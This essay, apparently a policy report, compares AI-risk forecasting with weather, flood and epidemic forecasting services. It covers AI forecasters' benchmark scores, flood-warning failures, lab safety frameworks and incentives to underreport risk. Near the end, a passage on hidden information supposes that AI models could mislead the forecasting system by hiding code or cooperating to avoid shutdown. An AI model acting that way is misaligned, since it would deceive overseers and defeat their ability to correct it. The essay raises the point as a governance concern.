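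AI's performance on real research tasks is still improving quickly. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. AI does worse on real research than on benchmarks, probably because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, whereas research inside a company involves old code, unclear goals and other people. METR's trend could therefore predict METR's own results well but be a poor forecast of when a lab's research will be automated. A security chief who uses the trend should first check how far real hacking by AI, or whatever else worries her, has lagged behind the tests.

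### AI systems as forecasters

AI can also make the forecasts. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI forecasts on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Software generates half of the questions from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

In October 2025 the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* extrapolated from an improvement of about 0.016 a year and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. LEAP also asked superforecasters when AI would beat their score. After the institute published the results in February 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually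 Said About ForecastBench* objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers and that the institute's full report differed a lot from its summary.

Abaluck, whose proposed tripwire relies on AI forecasters, reanalysed the ForecastBench data in June 2026. Superforecasters and the public had answered questions only in July 2024, so he had to compare forecasts of different events. He linked the two periods through two models that had answered the same questions for six rounds, in which GPT-4.1 consistently scored 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the winner in any round is partly lucky, he scored the recent model that earlier results would have led someone to pick, rather than the one that turned out best. It beat the best 2024 models by a margin that would arise by chance 1.3% of the time if there had been no improvement. The best models were about as good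 as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters.

A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the answers of several models. These extra steps probably explain part of the difference from Abaluck's result. The institute had projected parity for a few months later, but the actual date was well inside its projected range.

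Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing with forecasts that people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the comparison, but the institute gives the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies a different weakness. On the market questions, forecasters can see the current price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters. A system could therefore do well on that half by copying the price. Forecasters have no such price to copy when they estimate the chance that a lab's next model will pass a private hacking test.

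Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running live contests in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. The AI team's average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie, was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. It improved to −1.25 in spring 2026, a difference between the teams that was not statistically significant over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest score at −0.26, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. On ordinary questions, then, AI systems are now about as good as very good human forecasters.

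AI forecasts are also cheap. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that the makers of the top 15 systems in an autumn 2025 contest spent about 1.40 dollars per question. At that price, a lab could forecast four risks every day for about 2,000 dollars a year. A team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to forecast them once. Frequent forecasts would help the lab because a test result or a change of training plan could move the probabilities between quarterly meetings.

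The lab has two reasons to be careful with AI forecasters. First, they have underestimated AI progress along with everyone else, as the 5% for a Millennium problem shows, and a daily forecast that is always too low would give the lab false reassurance every day. Second, they are weaker on conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found them significantly worse on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?". The security chief needs this sort of forecast to choose between training in spring and training six months later. The institute is now testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it made.

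For now, the lab could sensibly call a meeting based on a cheap AI forecast, but require a human forecast before spending millions. The relief agencies in Bangladesh did something similar when they made phone calls based on the ten-day forecast but paid out money only on the five-day one.

### Forty forecasts in five years

The EU's proposed exercise would have companies answer forecasting questions twice a year. Suppose they forecast four risks: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. In five years each company would make 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 forecasts, but most would repeat the same information, which would make the record less useful.

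Suppose a company forecasts four risks every six months, and each forecast covers the next two years. By the end of the fifth year, only the forecasts issued in the first three years will have settled, which is seven per risk, or 28 in total. These also overlap: a forecast from January and one from the following July share 18 of their 24 months, and a cyberattack in those months would settle both. On average, two of the seven forecasts share 38% of their months. If their outcomes are correlated to the same degree, a standard formula for correlated samples gives 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.38), or about 2.1 independent forecasts per risk, which makes eight or nine for all four risks. The true number is probably lower, because one much stronger model could raise several risks at once.

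Forecasts with shorter deadlines produce more evidence about a forecaster's accuracy. The table shows how much, and what it could reveal about a forecaster who always gives 10% when the true chance is 20%. She counts as caught if so many of the events happen that a count at least that high would occur less than 5% of the time if the true chance were 10%.

| Each forecast covers | Settled after five years | Worth about this many independent forecasts | Chance of catching her |
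|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 28 | 8 | 20% |
| One year | 36 | 19 | 33% |
| Six months | 40 | 40 | 56% |

Even with six-month forecasts, which are the best case, a forecaster who reports every risk at half its true level has a 44% chance of going unnoticed. Six-month forecasts also come too late for a lab whose safeguards take nine months to build. One-year forecasts are a reasonable compromise for that lab, but a government that needs two years to pass a law would have almost nothing to check its forecasts against. Updating the forecasts every day would not help, because thousands of forecasts of the same few events can still be checked against only a few outcomes.

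Having 20 companies answer instead of one would not help calibration much either, because it would produce 800 forecasts of the same events. But it would make the companies easier to compare, because they would all answer the same questions. For example, the outcome of the olympiad question showed that the experts had been closer than the superforecasters, though not that they would be closer next time.

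Forty forecasts can also reveal a gross error. If forecasters give 2% to each of eight unrelated events and two of them happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because two or more would happen only about once in 100 times if the forecasts were calibrated. AI forecasts of the past few years have contained errors of roughly this size, so even a small record would have been worth keeping. A small record would not show whether a 1% forecast of a catastrophe should have been 0.1% or 3%.

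More evidence has to come from the smaller, more frequent events that Abaluck proposes to forecast, and AI forecasters make this affordable. But the 2022 tournament found no link between accuracy on short-run questions and views on the long-run risks, so a good score on the small events is weak evidence about the large ones. The questions also have to remain useful over time. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) noted in *Measurement in AI Policy* that researchers abandon easy tests for harder ones, which makes long-term progress hard to follow. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years, so a question written around it in 2025 would have stopped being informative before the second year's forecasts came due.

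## Responsibility: who forecasts, who warns and who decides

Even 40 scored forecasts may not be enough to expose a forecaster who reports every risk at half its true level. For some years, people who use AI forecasts will therefore need to know who employs the forecaster and what she would lose by raising an alarm, as well as her scores. Flood services deal with such pressures partly by giving different jobs to different organisations, but this division has its own dangers. In three recent floods, forecasters saw dangerous rain coming, yet more than 130 people died each time.

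### Forecast, warning and decision

A *forecast*, such as "heavy rain is likely on Wednesday", gives the chance of an event or its likely size. A *warning*, such as "stay off the ground floor tonight", tells particular people that they are in danger and what to do. A *decision*, such as closing the schools, commits somebody's money or authority.

Countries divide forecasting, warning and decision-making differently. In Germany, the national weather service forecasts rain, the states run the flood warnings, and local authorities and fire services protect people (Reinert, Klopries and Schüttrumpf, 2025, *Meteorological and Hydrological Data as a Basis for Issuing Flood Warnings*). The US National Weather Service forecasts floods and sends warnings directly to people's phones, but local officials decide whether to evacuate. In Spain, the state weather agency issues weather warnings, and the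 regional government sends the alert to phones.

The cost-loss rule gives one reason to separate forecasting from decision-making. A forecaster rarely knows what it costs to empty a town or which residents can't climb stairs, and a mayor knows more about both. The mayor also answers to voters for shutting the shops. A forecaster who isn't accountable for the closure has less reason to understate the probability to avoid it. The drawback is that a message must pass between organisations before anyone acts on it.

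### The Ahr valley, July 2021

The Ahr is a small river in Rhineland-Palatinate, in western Germany.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 11 a.m. | The weather service announced that more than 100 mm of rain might fall in places |
| 13 July, 9:40 a.m. | It issued its highest warning, for 80 to 180 mm in 48 hours |
| 13 July, early afternoon | The state environment office forecast a flow above the two-year flood |
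| 14 July, 11:17 a.m. | It raised this to above the 20-year flood |
| 14 July, 4:30 p.m. | The river passed the 50-year level at Altenahr |
| 14 July, 5:17 p.m. | The office forecast a flow above the 50-year flood, the top of its scale |
| 14 July, just after 11 p.m. | Evacuation orders reached residents |
| Night of 14–15 July | The river peaked at about 10 metres at Altenahr |

The rain forecast was good. For the worst two days, the median of ECMWF's ensemble reached 107 mm, and gauges in the worst-hit areas averaged 120 mm. The river forecast was much worse. The state office expected a peak of about 7 metres at Altenahr, 3 metres too low, and announced the top hazard level 47 minutes after the river had passed it. Five of the eight gauges that Reinert and colleagues examined on the Ahr failed. The forecasts also did not show which streets would flood.

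The office also sent its last two forecasts to a warning app, but they gave a hazard level for the whole river basin, which is closer to a forecast than to a warning. Journal News' *German prosecutors launch probe over deadly floods* reports the prosecutors' initial finding that evacuation orders and app warnings did not reach residents until just after 11 p.m. Of the 135 people who died in the valley, twelve drowned on the ground floor of a home for disabled people, and the chief prosecutor thought an earlier and clearer warning could have saved at least those twelve.

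Many of them could probably have been saved without a perfect river forecast. Even 7 metres was nearly twice the highest level measured at Altenahr before 2021 (3.71 metres).

German investigators have not agreed on who failed. Prosecutors investigated the head of the district and a member of his crisis team for negligent homicide, but closed the case in April 2024 for lack of sufficient grounds for suspicion (The Local, 2024). That decision did not establish whether the evacuation orders came in time. A committee of the state parliament heard 226 witnesses. Aussiedlerbote's *Thousands of pages on disaster* reports that the governing parties emphasised the district head's shortcomings, while the opposition criticised the state government and the authorities under it. Each side was mostly blaming the other's officials, since the district head belonged to the largest opposition party.

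### Valencia, October 2024

| 29 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | The state weather agency issued a red warning for two of the province's four zones |
| 12:23 p.m. | The central government's delegate offered the region a military emergency unit, which it accepted at 2:53 p.m. |
| 6 p.m. | The Poio ravine was overflowing |
| About 6:35 p.m. | The region's emergency committee discussed an alert to phones, because it feared a dam would break |
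| 6:43 p.m. | The river authority emailed a warning about the ravine |
| 8:11 p.m. | The region sent the alert, advising people to avoid travel |
| 8:57 p.m. | It sent another, advising them to stay at home and get to a high place |

Most of the victims had drowned by 8:11 p.m., according to Ara's *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered*. The Leader's *Two Years of Grief* (2026) puts the toll at 233 dead and two missing.

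Ara's *This was the minute-by-minute report of the DANA day* (2025) reconstructs the day from the court investigation. (DANA is the Spanish abbreviation for this kind of storm.) In the early evening the committee focused on the dam and overlooked the ravine, where most of the deaths occurred. The emergency line took 2,438 calls between 5 and 6 p.m. Its technicians did not tell senior officials that the ravine was overflowing, partly because they were not authorised to interrupt the committee and partly because five people from the river authority were already attending by video. They were also overwhelmed and had under half the planned staff.

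The investigating judge thinks the officials had enough information. "The problem doesn't lie in the absence of information," she wrote, according to Reuters. In her view, people ignored it, failed to understand it, or did not take decisions that were theirs to take. The Olive Press (2025) reports her argument that the weather agency's forecasts should have led to a meeting of the emergency committee that morning. In October 2026 she wrote that there were clear indications that the region's former interior minister and the former head of its emergency agency could have prevented deaths in one district of the city. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) adds that she faulted both officials' grasp of their own powers and the wording of the alert. No court has convicted either of them. In March 2026 the regional high court declined to investigate the region's former president,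 who had not answered two calls from the minister on the day of the flood.

Others blame the forecasters. Alicante Today reports that a court opened preliminary proceedings against the river authority and the weather agency after a complaint accused the river authority of warning too late. A red warning covers whole zones of a province and does not identify individual ravines. A forecaster quoted by DW explains that models can show such a storm coming, but that often nobody can say where the rain will fall, or how much, until a few hours before.

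Other organisations did act on the same forecasts. The University of Valencia suspended classes the day before the flood, a decision the regional president called excessive at a meeting the next afternoon. A university loses little by closing for a day, so by the cost-loss rule it should act at a lower probability than a government that would have to close a region. But the government could have called a committee together early, as the judge wanted, at almost no cost.

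### Texas, July 2025

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | The National Weather Service issued a flood watch, with up to 7 inches (180 mm) of rain in places |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | It sent a flash flood warning to phones in the Hunt area, on the Guadalupe River |
| 4:03 a.m. | It raised this to a flash flood emergency, its most urgent alert |
| About 5:30 a.m. | Kerr County's emergency coordinator and its top executive woke up |
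| 5:36 a.m. | The Weather Service issued an emergency for the river from Hunt past Kerrville |
| Around dawn | The flood peaked between Hunt and Kerrville |

The rain was heavier than forecast, with up to 12 inches (300 mm) in places. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the river at Hunt rose 22 feet (6.7 metres) in two hours. At least 137 people died across central and west Texas.

The Weather Service did not need a local official to pass on its warnings, so there was no bottleneck like Valencia's here. But the warnings went out in the middle of a holiday night. The county's coordinator was ill and had missed two state conference calls the day before, and the county's top executive was out of town. Both told legislators they'd had no idea what was coming. The river authority had applied for grants for a flood warning system but never built one. The 1:14 a.m. warning was also the ninth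 for that stretch of river since 2020, according to Kerr County Lead, and the previous eight had passed without mass casualties.

A one-in-nine chance is still high for anyone who can act easily. Camp Mystic, a summer camp where girls and their counsellors died, needed only to wake the children and take them to higher ground. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concludes that the camp had no emergency plans that met state requirements and did not evacuate in time "despite ample opportunity to do so". KSAT (2026) reports that the camp had taken the counsellors' phones and given them no radios. The committees did not try to settle legal responsibility, which families are pursuing in court. They also examined only the camp, although most of the deaths happened elsewhere.

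Members of Congress asked the inspector general of the Weather Service's parent department to examine the service's conduct. OIG (2026) found that the local office had coordinated with its partners and issued multiple alerts on 3 and 4 July. The inspector general's office is examining staffing levels separately.

In July 2026 the Guadalupe flooded again. At one gauge it rose 32 feet (nearly 10 metres) in four hours, and forecasters expected a crest similar to the year before, but far fewer people died. A Weather Service hydrologist told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the water had come all at once in 2025 but in stages in 2026, so the lower death toll is not clear evidence that better warnings saved lives.

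### Would better forecasts have helped?

In all three places somebody had forecast dangerous rain at least half a day ahead, but clear instructions came too late or when people were asleep. The earlier failures differed. A better forecast would have helped most on the Ahr, where the environment office underestimated the river and had lost many of its gauges. In Valencia, the committee needed someone watching the ravine who was allowed to interrupt it. Kerr County needed a coordinator on duty, and the camp needed a plan. A forecast of 12 inches instead of 7 might have persuaded somebody to stay up, but it would not have provided the coordinator or the plan.

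These conclusions come from investigations of disasters, which give little evidence of how often the same arrangements worked. Valencia's officials have presumably received red warnings that weren't followed by a disaster. The one email that mattered on 29 October is easy to pick out now, but the committee received it among thousands of emergency calls. Hindsight is a good reason to be slow to blame individuals, but it doesn't weaken the case for an easy readiness step, such as an automatic morning meeting after any red warning.

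Better warnings may get people out in time, but they don't stop houses from flooding. Germany has improved its warnings since 2021. Yet Schüttrumpf, one of the researchers who studied the Ahr warnings, said five years after the flood that a similar storm over any of 33 comparable German regions would flood a very similar area, according to Clean Energy Wire.

### When the forecaster pays for the alarm

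Public weather services publish their own errors, as the National Hurricane Center does every year. Users need to know the size of past errors to allow for them, and evidence of steady improvement helps a service make its case for funding. Bad forecasts are also hard to hide, because everybody can see whether it rained. The most important reason is that forecasters do not have to pay for the evacuations that follow their hurricane forecasts.

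Forecasters behave differently when they expect to be penalized for a false alarm. US tornado forecasters seem to have raised their threshold for warning after criticism of false alarms, and one English flood officer expected a bad score for warning of a flood that didn't come. These forecasters risked only a reprimand or a poor score. Suppose instead that a lab's forecasters believe there is an 8% chance that its next model will be dangerous, and a forecast of 5% or more would oblige the lab to spend $10 million. If they report 4%, the lab saves the money. By their own estimate, there is a 92% chance that the model won't be dangerous and nobody will learn that they lowered the number. Even if it is dangerous, they can point out that events with a 4% chance sometimes occur.

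This can happen without anyone lying, because people who must choose a number between 3% and 10% may sincerely find the arguments for 4% more convincing when their own project depends on that number.

### Labs as their own forecasters

An AI lab usually writes the test for a dangerous ability, runs it, forecasts when a model will pass, and decides how to respond. The Future of Life Institute compared how labs' policies assigned these decisions as of late 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to go ahead, and the board and a trust that helps oversee the company then reviewed their decision. At OpenAI, the leadership could reject an internal advisory group's recommendation, and a board committee could reverse the leadership's decision. xAI did not define how it reached such decisions. The institute found no public safety framework from the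 Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Internal checks are better than none, but the people who make them mostly work for the company that would lose money from a delay. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. The scores cover only written commitments, so some labs may do more than their documents promise. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which is a small sum for these companies but still gives them a reason to word their frameworks loosely.

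Anthropic has argued that thresholds discourage honesty when crossing them triggers burdensome measures. According to GovAI's analysis of the company's 2026 policy, one justification for the rewrite was that crossing a threshold under the old rules could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare a crossing, which could mislead outsiders about the risk. The new policy loosened the link between the declaration and the response. Nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it did not have to halt anything. This one case doesn't prove that the looser link led to the declaration. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, so it had another reason to disclose.

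Weakening the link between a forecast and the duty to act on it makes the forecast more believable but less useful. If a flood service found that mayors were suppressing forecasts to avoid evacuations, it could improve the forecasts by abolishing the duty to evacuate. Most people would instead prefer to have someone other than the mayors make the forecasts.

A lab can object that outsiders don't know enough to do the forecasting because they can't see unreleased models, training plans or failed experiments. This objection has some support, since the biology experts surveyed in 2025 expected AI to match top virologists after 2030, although a released model already had. But that is a reason to give outsiders access. Once METR had Anthropic's unredacted August risk report, it could check the company's estimate of its own acceleration.

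### Three ways to separate the jobs

*Outside reviewers* would check forecasts that the lab makes. According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy requires independent review of a risk report only when the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. Anthropic says wider review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations do it. GovAI answers that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. Reviewers who depend on a lab's invitation also have a reason to soften their criticism. The Weather Service could not choose whether the inspector general examined its conduct in Texas, and a law could likewise stop labs from refusing review.

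A *public forecasting office* would issue its own probabilities for the same defined events at every lab. Labs would have to give it test results and training plans in confidence, much as national flood services supply river readings to EFAS. This option most closely resembles a weather service, and the office could also run Abaluck's proposed tripwire. It would struggle to match labs' salaries, and it would hold secrets that many governments would like to steal. It might not be neutral either, because a government that wants its companies to lead the world in AI would also have something to lose from a high forecast. The office should therefore not order pauses itself. If it did, it would be blamed for every unnecessary one, and its forecasters would face the same pressure as a lab's own forecasters.

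*Pooled anonymous estimates*, the option under discussion among signatories of the EU's code, would be the least burdensome. Anonymity may make companies more candid, but pooling can't remove a bias they all share. If five companies each believe a probability is 20% but report 10%, the average is 10%, and readers can't tell that the companies underreported. Companies would have the most reason to underreport if a regulator tied action to the average, so pooled figures are a poor basis for triggering action.

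A regulator could reasonably start with pooled estimates and compulsory outside review, and build a public office if the two kept disagreeing. Under either arrangement, somebody has to receive the forecast. An outside forecaster who sees the probability jump on a Friday night needs phone numbers for an on-duty person at the lab and a backup, both of whom are allowed to stop a training run and must reply within a set time.

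## Limits of the comparison with the weather

People who want AI forecasters to copy weather services are arguing by analogy. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Environmental forecasts became usable because forecasters issued them on a schedule, shaped them with their users, stated the uncertainty and scored the results.
2. Decisions about AI have the same form as decisions about floods. Somebody can pay a cost now to avoid a larger loss that may or may not come.
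3. The conditions that let those practices work for floods also hold for AI.

If all three premises are true, the same practices should make AI forecasts usable. People who make the comparison rarely state the premise about conditions, and most objections are to that premise.

The historical premise is hard to test, because weather forecasts became more accurate during the same decades in which they became services. Two cases partly separate accuracy from service. The US Weather Bureau began publishing rain percentages when its local forecasts beat the base rate by only about a fifth, so a service can start with modest skill. Water-quality forecasters can predict temperature and oxygen fairly well five days ahead, yet few of them have users, which suggests that skill alone does not create a service. Valencia had a red warning on the morning of its flood, so the practices don't guarantee good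 decisions and look closer to necessary than sufficient.

The premise about decisions fits some AI choices better than others. A security chief who can order better-guarded computers is in much the same position as a shop owner who can put up flood barriers. A government deciding whether to allow a model that might do irreversible harm has no agreed figure for the cost of blocking it or the loss it might cause. The comparison is most reliable for preparations that one organisation can pay for and carry out alone.

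### No laws, and a past that may mislead

Physics-based weather models use equations for motion and heat to calculate tomorrow's weather from today's. Nobody has equations that use this year's computing power to calculate how well AI systems will be able to break into computer networks next year.

Weather services have managed without such equations in some products. Forecasters set the 1965 rain percentages mainly by judgment, and machine-learning weather models don't solve the equations either. But those models learned from decades of weather that obeyed the same physics throughout, while AI forecasters have only a few years of comparable data. They do have some regular trends to work with, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to computer hardware and chess ratings, which improved steadily for decades. They also argue that the success of human judgment in forecasting geopolitics gives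 some hope for forecasting the parts of AI progress that are hard to measure. Without comparable laws, AI forecasts will probably have less skill and shorter useful lead times, but this doesn't rule out a forecasting service.

Trends can also change, as when METR's task-length trend sped up. River forecasters had a similar problem in Grand Forks in 1997, when the flood rose above any level at which they had measured the flow. One remedy is to correct the model with each new observation. FLARE does this every day, so it can keep up with gradual changes in a lake's behaviour.

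Epidemic forecasters have tried another approach for diseases with hardly any history. The method of analogues searches old outbreaks for stretches that resemble the current one and uses what happened next as the forecast. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* replaces the missing history with a library of simulated outbreaks. On early COVID-19 data from the four most populous US states, the paper reports fairly wide forecast ranges that often contained the real counts. An AI forecaster could similarly simulate many paths of progress, including sudden accelerations and stalls, and keep those that match recent test scores. The forecast would still depend on whether the simulations included the right kinds of path.

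### Rare events and late answers

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, while one who gives a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 may wait nine years and still learn very little about how good the forecast was.

Some environmental forecasts also take a long time to evaluate. The seasonal forecast of algae on Lake Erie can be checked only once a year, so ten years of forecasting produces ten outcomes. The five-day outlooks can be checked far more often, but they test a different skill.

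Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2020 that experts ranked checking partly unresolved forecasts among the most important problems in the field. A forecaster can make such checks possible by writing down what she expects to happen before the forecast resolves. If she gives a 30% chance that AI will run a research laboratory by 2030, she can also state what she expects AI to do in a laboratory by next March.

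Abaluck, who proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation, suggests several events whose outcomes could be known early. In one test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview the code that trains a small neural network and asked it to make the training faster. The model made it about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. Testers could repeat this with larger systems and see whether forecasters predicted the speed-up. Forecasters could also predict how many people an AI system can persuade to buy a product on a fixed budget, or how well it solves problems in a biology laboratory.

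These events are useful only if forecasters who predict them well also predict disasters well. That assumption is fairly safe for rivers, because the same water and valley produce both small and large floods. It is weaker for AI, where a disaster also requires an attacker or an accident.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Most weather warnings protect people without affecting the weather, so a forecaster can compare the probability she gave with what happened. AI forecasts can be harder to check this way because labs, investors and regulators read them and react, which can change the events being forecast.

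Some reactions to a forecast help make it come true. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount how Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip followed a smooth curve. The curve, known as Moore's Law, predicted progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association put it into a formal plan for the industry. After that, it probably stayed accurate partly because companies worked to keep up with it. An investor who pays for a data centre because of a forecast of rapid AI progress may also help make that forecast come true.

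Other reactions to a forecast make it wrong. In an invented example, a lab has agreed to lock down its model files if the forecast chance of a theft in the next year reaches 10%. The true chance is 20% if the lab does nothing and 2% if it locks them down.

- If the forecaster publishes 20%, the lab acts, and the chance falls to 2%.
- If she publishes 2%, the lab does nothing, and the chance is 20%.

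No single percentage can be right if the lab acts only on forecasts of 10% or more. Any such forecast is too high, because the lab's action cuts the real chance to 2%, and any lower forecast is too low, because the chance stays at 20%. The forecaster therefore has to publish both figures, one for each case. A single forecast could be right if the lab instead raised its security spending gradually as the forecast rose. For example, if each ten points in the forecast cut the real chance by one point, a forecast of about 18% would be right.

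When reservoir operators release water, they change the lake and the river they are forecasting. Lake Mendocino's model avoids this problem by forecasting the lake without any flood releases, so the forecast stays valid whatever the operators decide. FLARE's pair of oxygen forecasts works the same way.

Scoring AI forecasts is harder than scoring weather forecasts, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. If a forecaster puts the chance of theft without action at 20% when it is really 5%, the lab will lock down its files every time, and nobody will find out that she exaggerated. Reservoir engineers can largely avoid this problem because their gauges record the water that came in, so they can calculate afterwards how full the lake would have been under the old rules. A lab cannot calculate what a thief would have done if its files had been unprotected.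 It could still score the forecasts for the action it took and check some of the facts behind the other forecast, such as how often people tried to break in.

Abaluck's tripwire is meant to make labs more careful, so he does not mind if that makes its forecasts wrong. He does not ask for a forecast under each possible regulation, because those forecasts would depend heavily on the details of the regulation. A regulator could also limit investors' reactions by keeping a forecast confidential for a year before publishing it. The delay would weaken outside scrutiny, so the regulator would need to give a dated copy to someone independent on the day the forecast was issued.

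### Hidden information

Unlike flood forecasters, AI forecasters may face opponents who distort the evidence. A lab can withhold a bad test result or train its models to do well on whatever measure a regulator uses. The closest environmental parallel is the bathing-water law, which limits how many polluted samples an authority can discount, but lawmakers could assume that nobody would make the sea itself seem cleaner than it was.

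Abaluck proposes using several AI forecasters with different origins, without telling labs which ones the regulator uses. Each would run on a secure computer with no outside network connection and give out only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator, so that one company's model could not leak another's secrets. Auditors would check that labs had handed over complete records. A lab that deliberately hid evidence could face large fines, lose its permission to train advanced models, or face criminal charges.

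His proposal also has to deal with AI models that mislead the forecasting system, for example by hiding code from it or cooperating with it to avoid a shutdown. He doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely and wants the forecasters to allow for it in their probabilities. The comparison with environmental services is weakest on this point because they have no experience with the problem.

### Epidemics, the closest earlier attempt

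Epidemics resemble AI progress in ways that make them hard to forecast. New variants upset old patterns, people change their behaviour when they hear that cases are rising, and growth can be fast. The United States has tried to build something like a weather service for epidemics, so its experience is better evidence for the AI case than flood forecasting is.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has run flu forecasting contests almost every winter since 2013. In April 2020 it set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the aim was a standard set of short-term forecasts that people could compare. Teams submitted forecasts in one format, and the Hub took the median to produce an ensemble that, unlike most weather ensembles, combined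 different teams' models.

The CDC began posting ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases on 6 August 2020 and stopped in December 2021 because they were unreliable. To find out why, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues scored about 9.7 million forecasts made one to four weeks ahead in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024).

Each team gave ranges as well as a central estimate, and a 95% range should contain the real count 19 times in 20. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% ranges for states contained the count less than half the time, even one week ahead. The teams' 50% ranges never contained it more than 36% of the time. Only seven of 22 models beat a simple reference at the state level, and 11 did so nationally. The reference repeated last week's number, with a range based on earlier errors. Because its ranges were wider, it beat many models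 even while cases were rising or falling. The ensemble did better than the reference overall, but its own ranges were still too narrow. Its last posted forecasts, made as the Omicron variant spread, had the worst scores of all.

Lopez and colleagues give several reasons why case forecasts performed poorly. Rising case counts are among the earliest signs of a new wave, so forecasters had few earlier signals to use. Forecasts of deaths did better because deaths follow cases, but that delay also makes them less useful. Most teams forecast too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling. Only three of 26 models assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. Forecasts were generally worse for small places, where they would have been most useful to officials.

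AI forecasters face the same trade-off between what is easy to forecast and what is useful to forecast. They can predict next quarter's score on an established test fairly well, but a lab would gain more from knowing when the trend will speed up. Like the epidemic teams, they have mostly underestimated growth. A lab's plans for computing power and training runs might serve as an early signal, as case counts did for deaths, but outsiders usually can't see those plans.

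Researchers could use the Hub's archive to measure the failure in detail, but not to explain it fully. The most accurate model, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models using weights its team chose by hand each week. The team stopped submitting its forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Teams described their methods so briefly that Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the model had made it accurate. An archive of AI forecasts should therefore record how people made each forecast as well as its value.

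CDC deserves some credit for withdrawing the forecasts, since many services never withdraw a bad product. But it did so 13 months after the ranges had failed badly in November 2020. With a rule set in advance, such as stopping after four weeks in which the 95% ranges contain fewer than half the counts, CDC would have withdrawn them much sooner.

### The epidemic centre since 2022

Four months after the withdrawal, CDC opened its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics. CDC (2022) described part of the plan as "the equivalent of the National Weather Service for infectious diseases" and put the initial funding at 200 million dollars. Johnson (2022) reported in *CDC launches new forecasting center for future pandemics* that the centre's leaders said problems in collecting data had hampered COVID-19 predictions.

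The centre has since built up a working service. CDC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* reports 40 tools and support for 19 outbreak responses since 2021. One tool simulates a measles outbreak and lets officials switch isolation, quarantine and vaccination on and off. The centre also estimates whether each disease is currently spreading or declining, which is easier than forecasting case numbers weeks ahead. For the coming winter, it publishes a range of scenarios drawn from CDC's *Respiratory Disease Season Outlooks* (2024), which combine expert judgment, past data and modelling.

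People outside the agency use these products. In September 2026 the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers judged in *Outbreak Outlook* that the summer COVID-19 wave had probably peaked (Rivers, 2026). She based this on the centre's estimate that infections were level or falling in 15 states, and on test results and emergency visits. Lopez and colleagues recommend relying on several indicators in this way.

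Turning points are still difficult to forecast. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), the flu ensemble came seventh of 39 models last winter and was one of 12 that beat the simple reference in every state. Yet its forecast ranges missed the steep rise in hospital admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January. Hospitals planning their staffing would have needed the forecast most in those weeks. In October 2026 CDC launched a more local forecasting site, which it says identifies state-level peaks two to three weeks earlier than older approaches did (WSB-TV, *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever*, 2026). The site has not yet been through a full winter.

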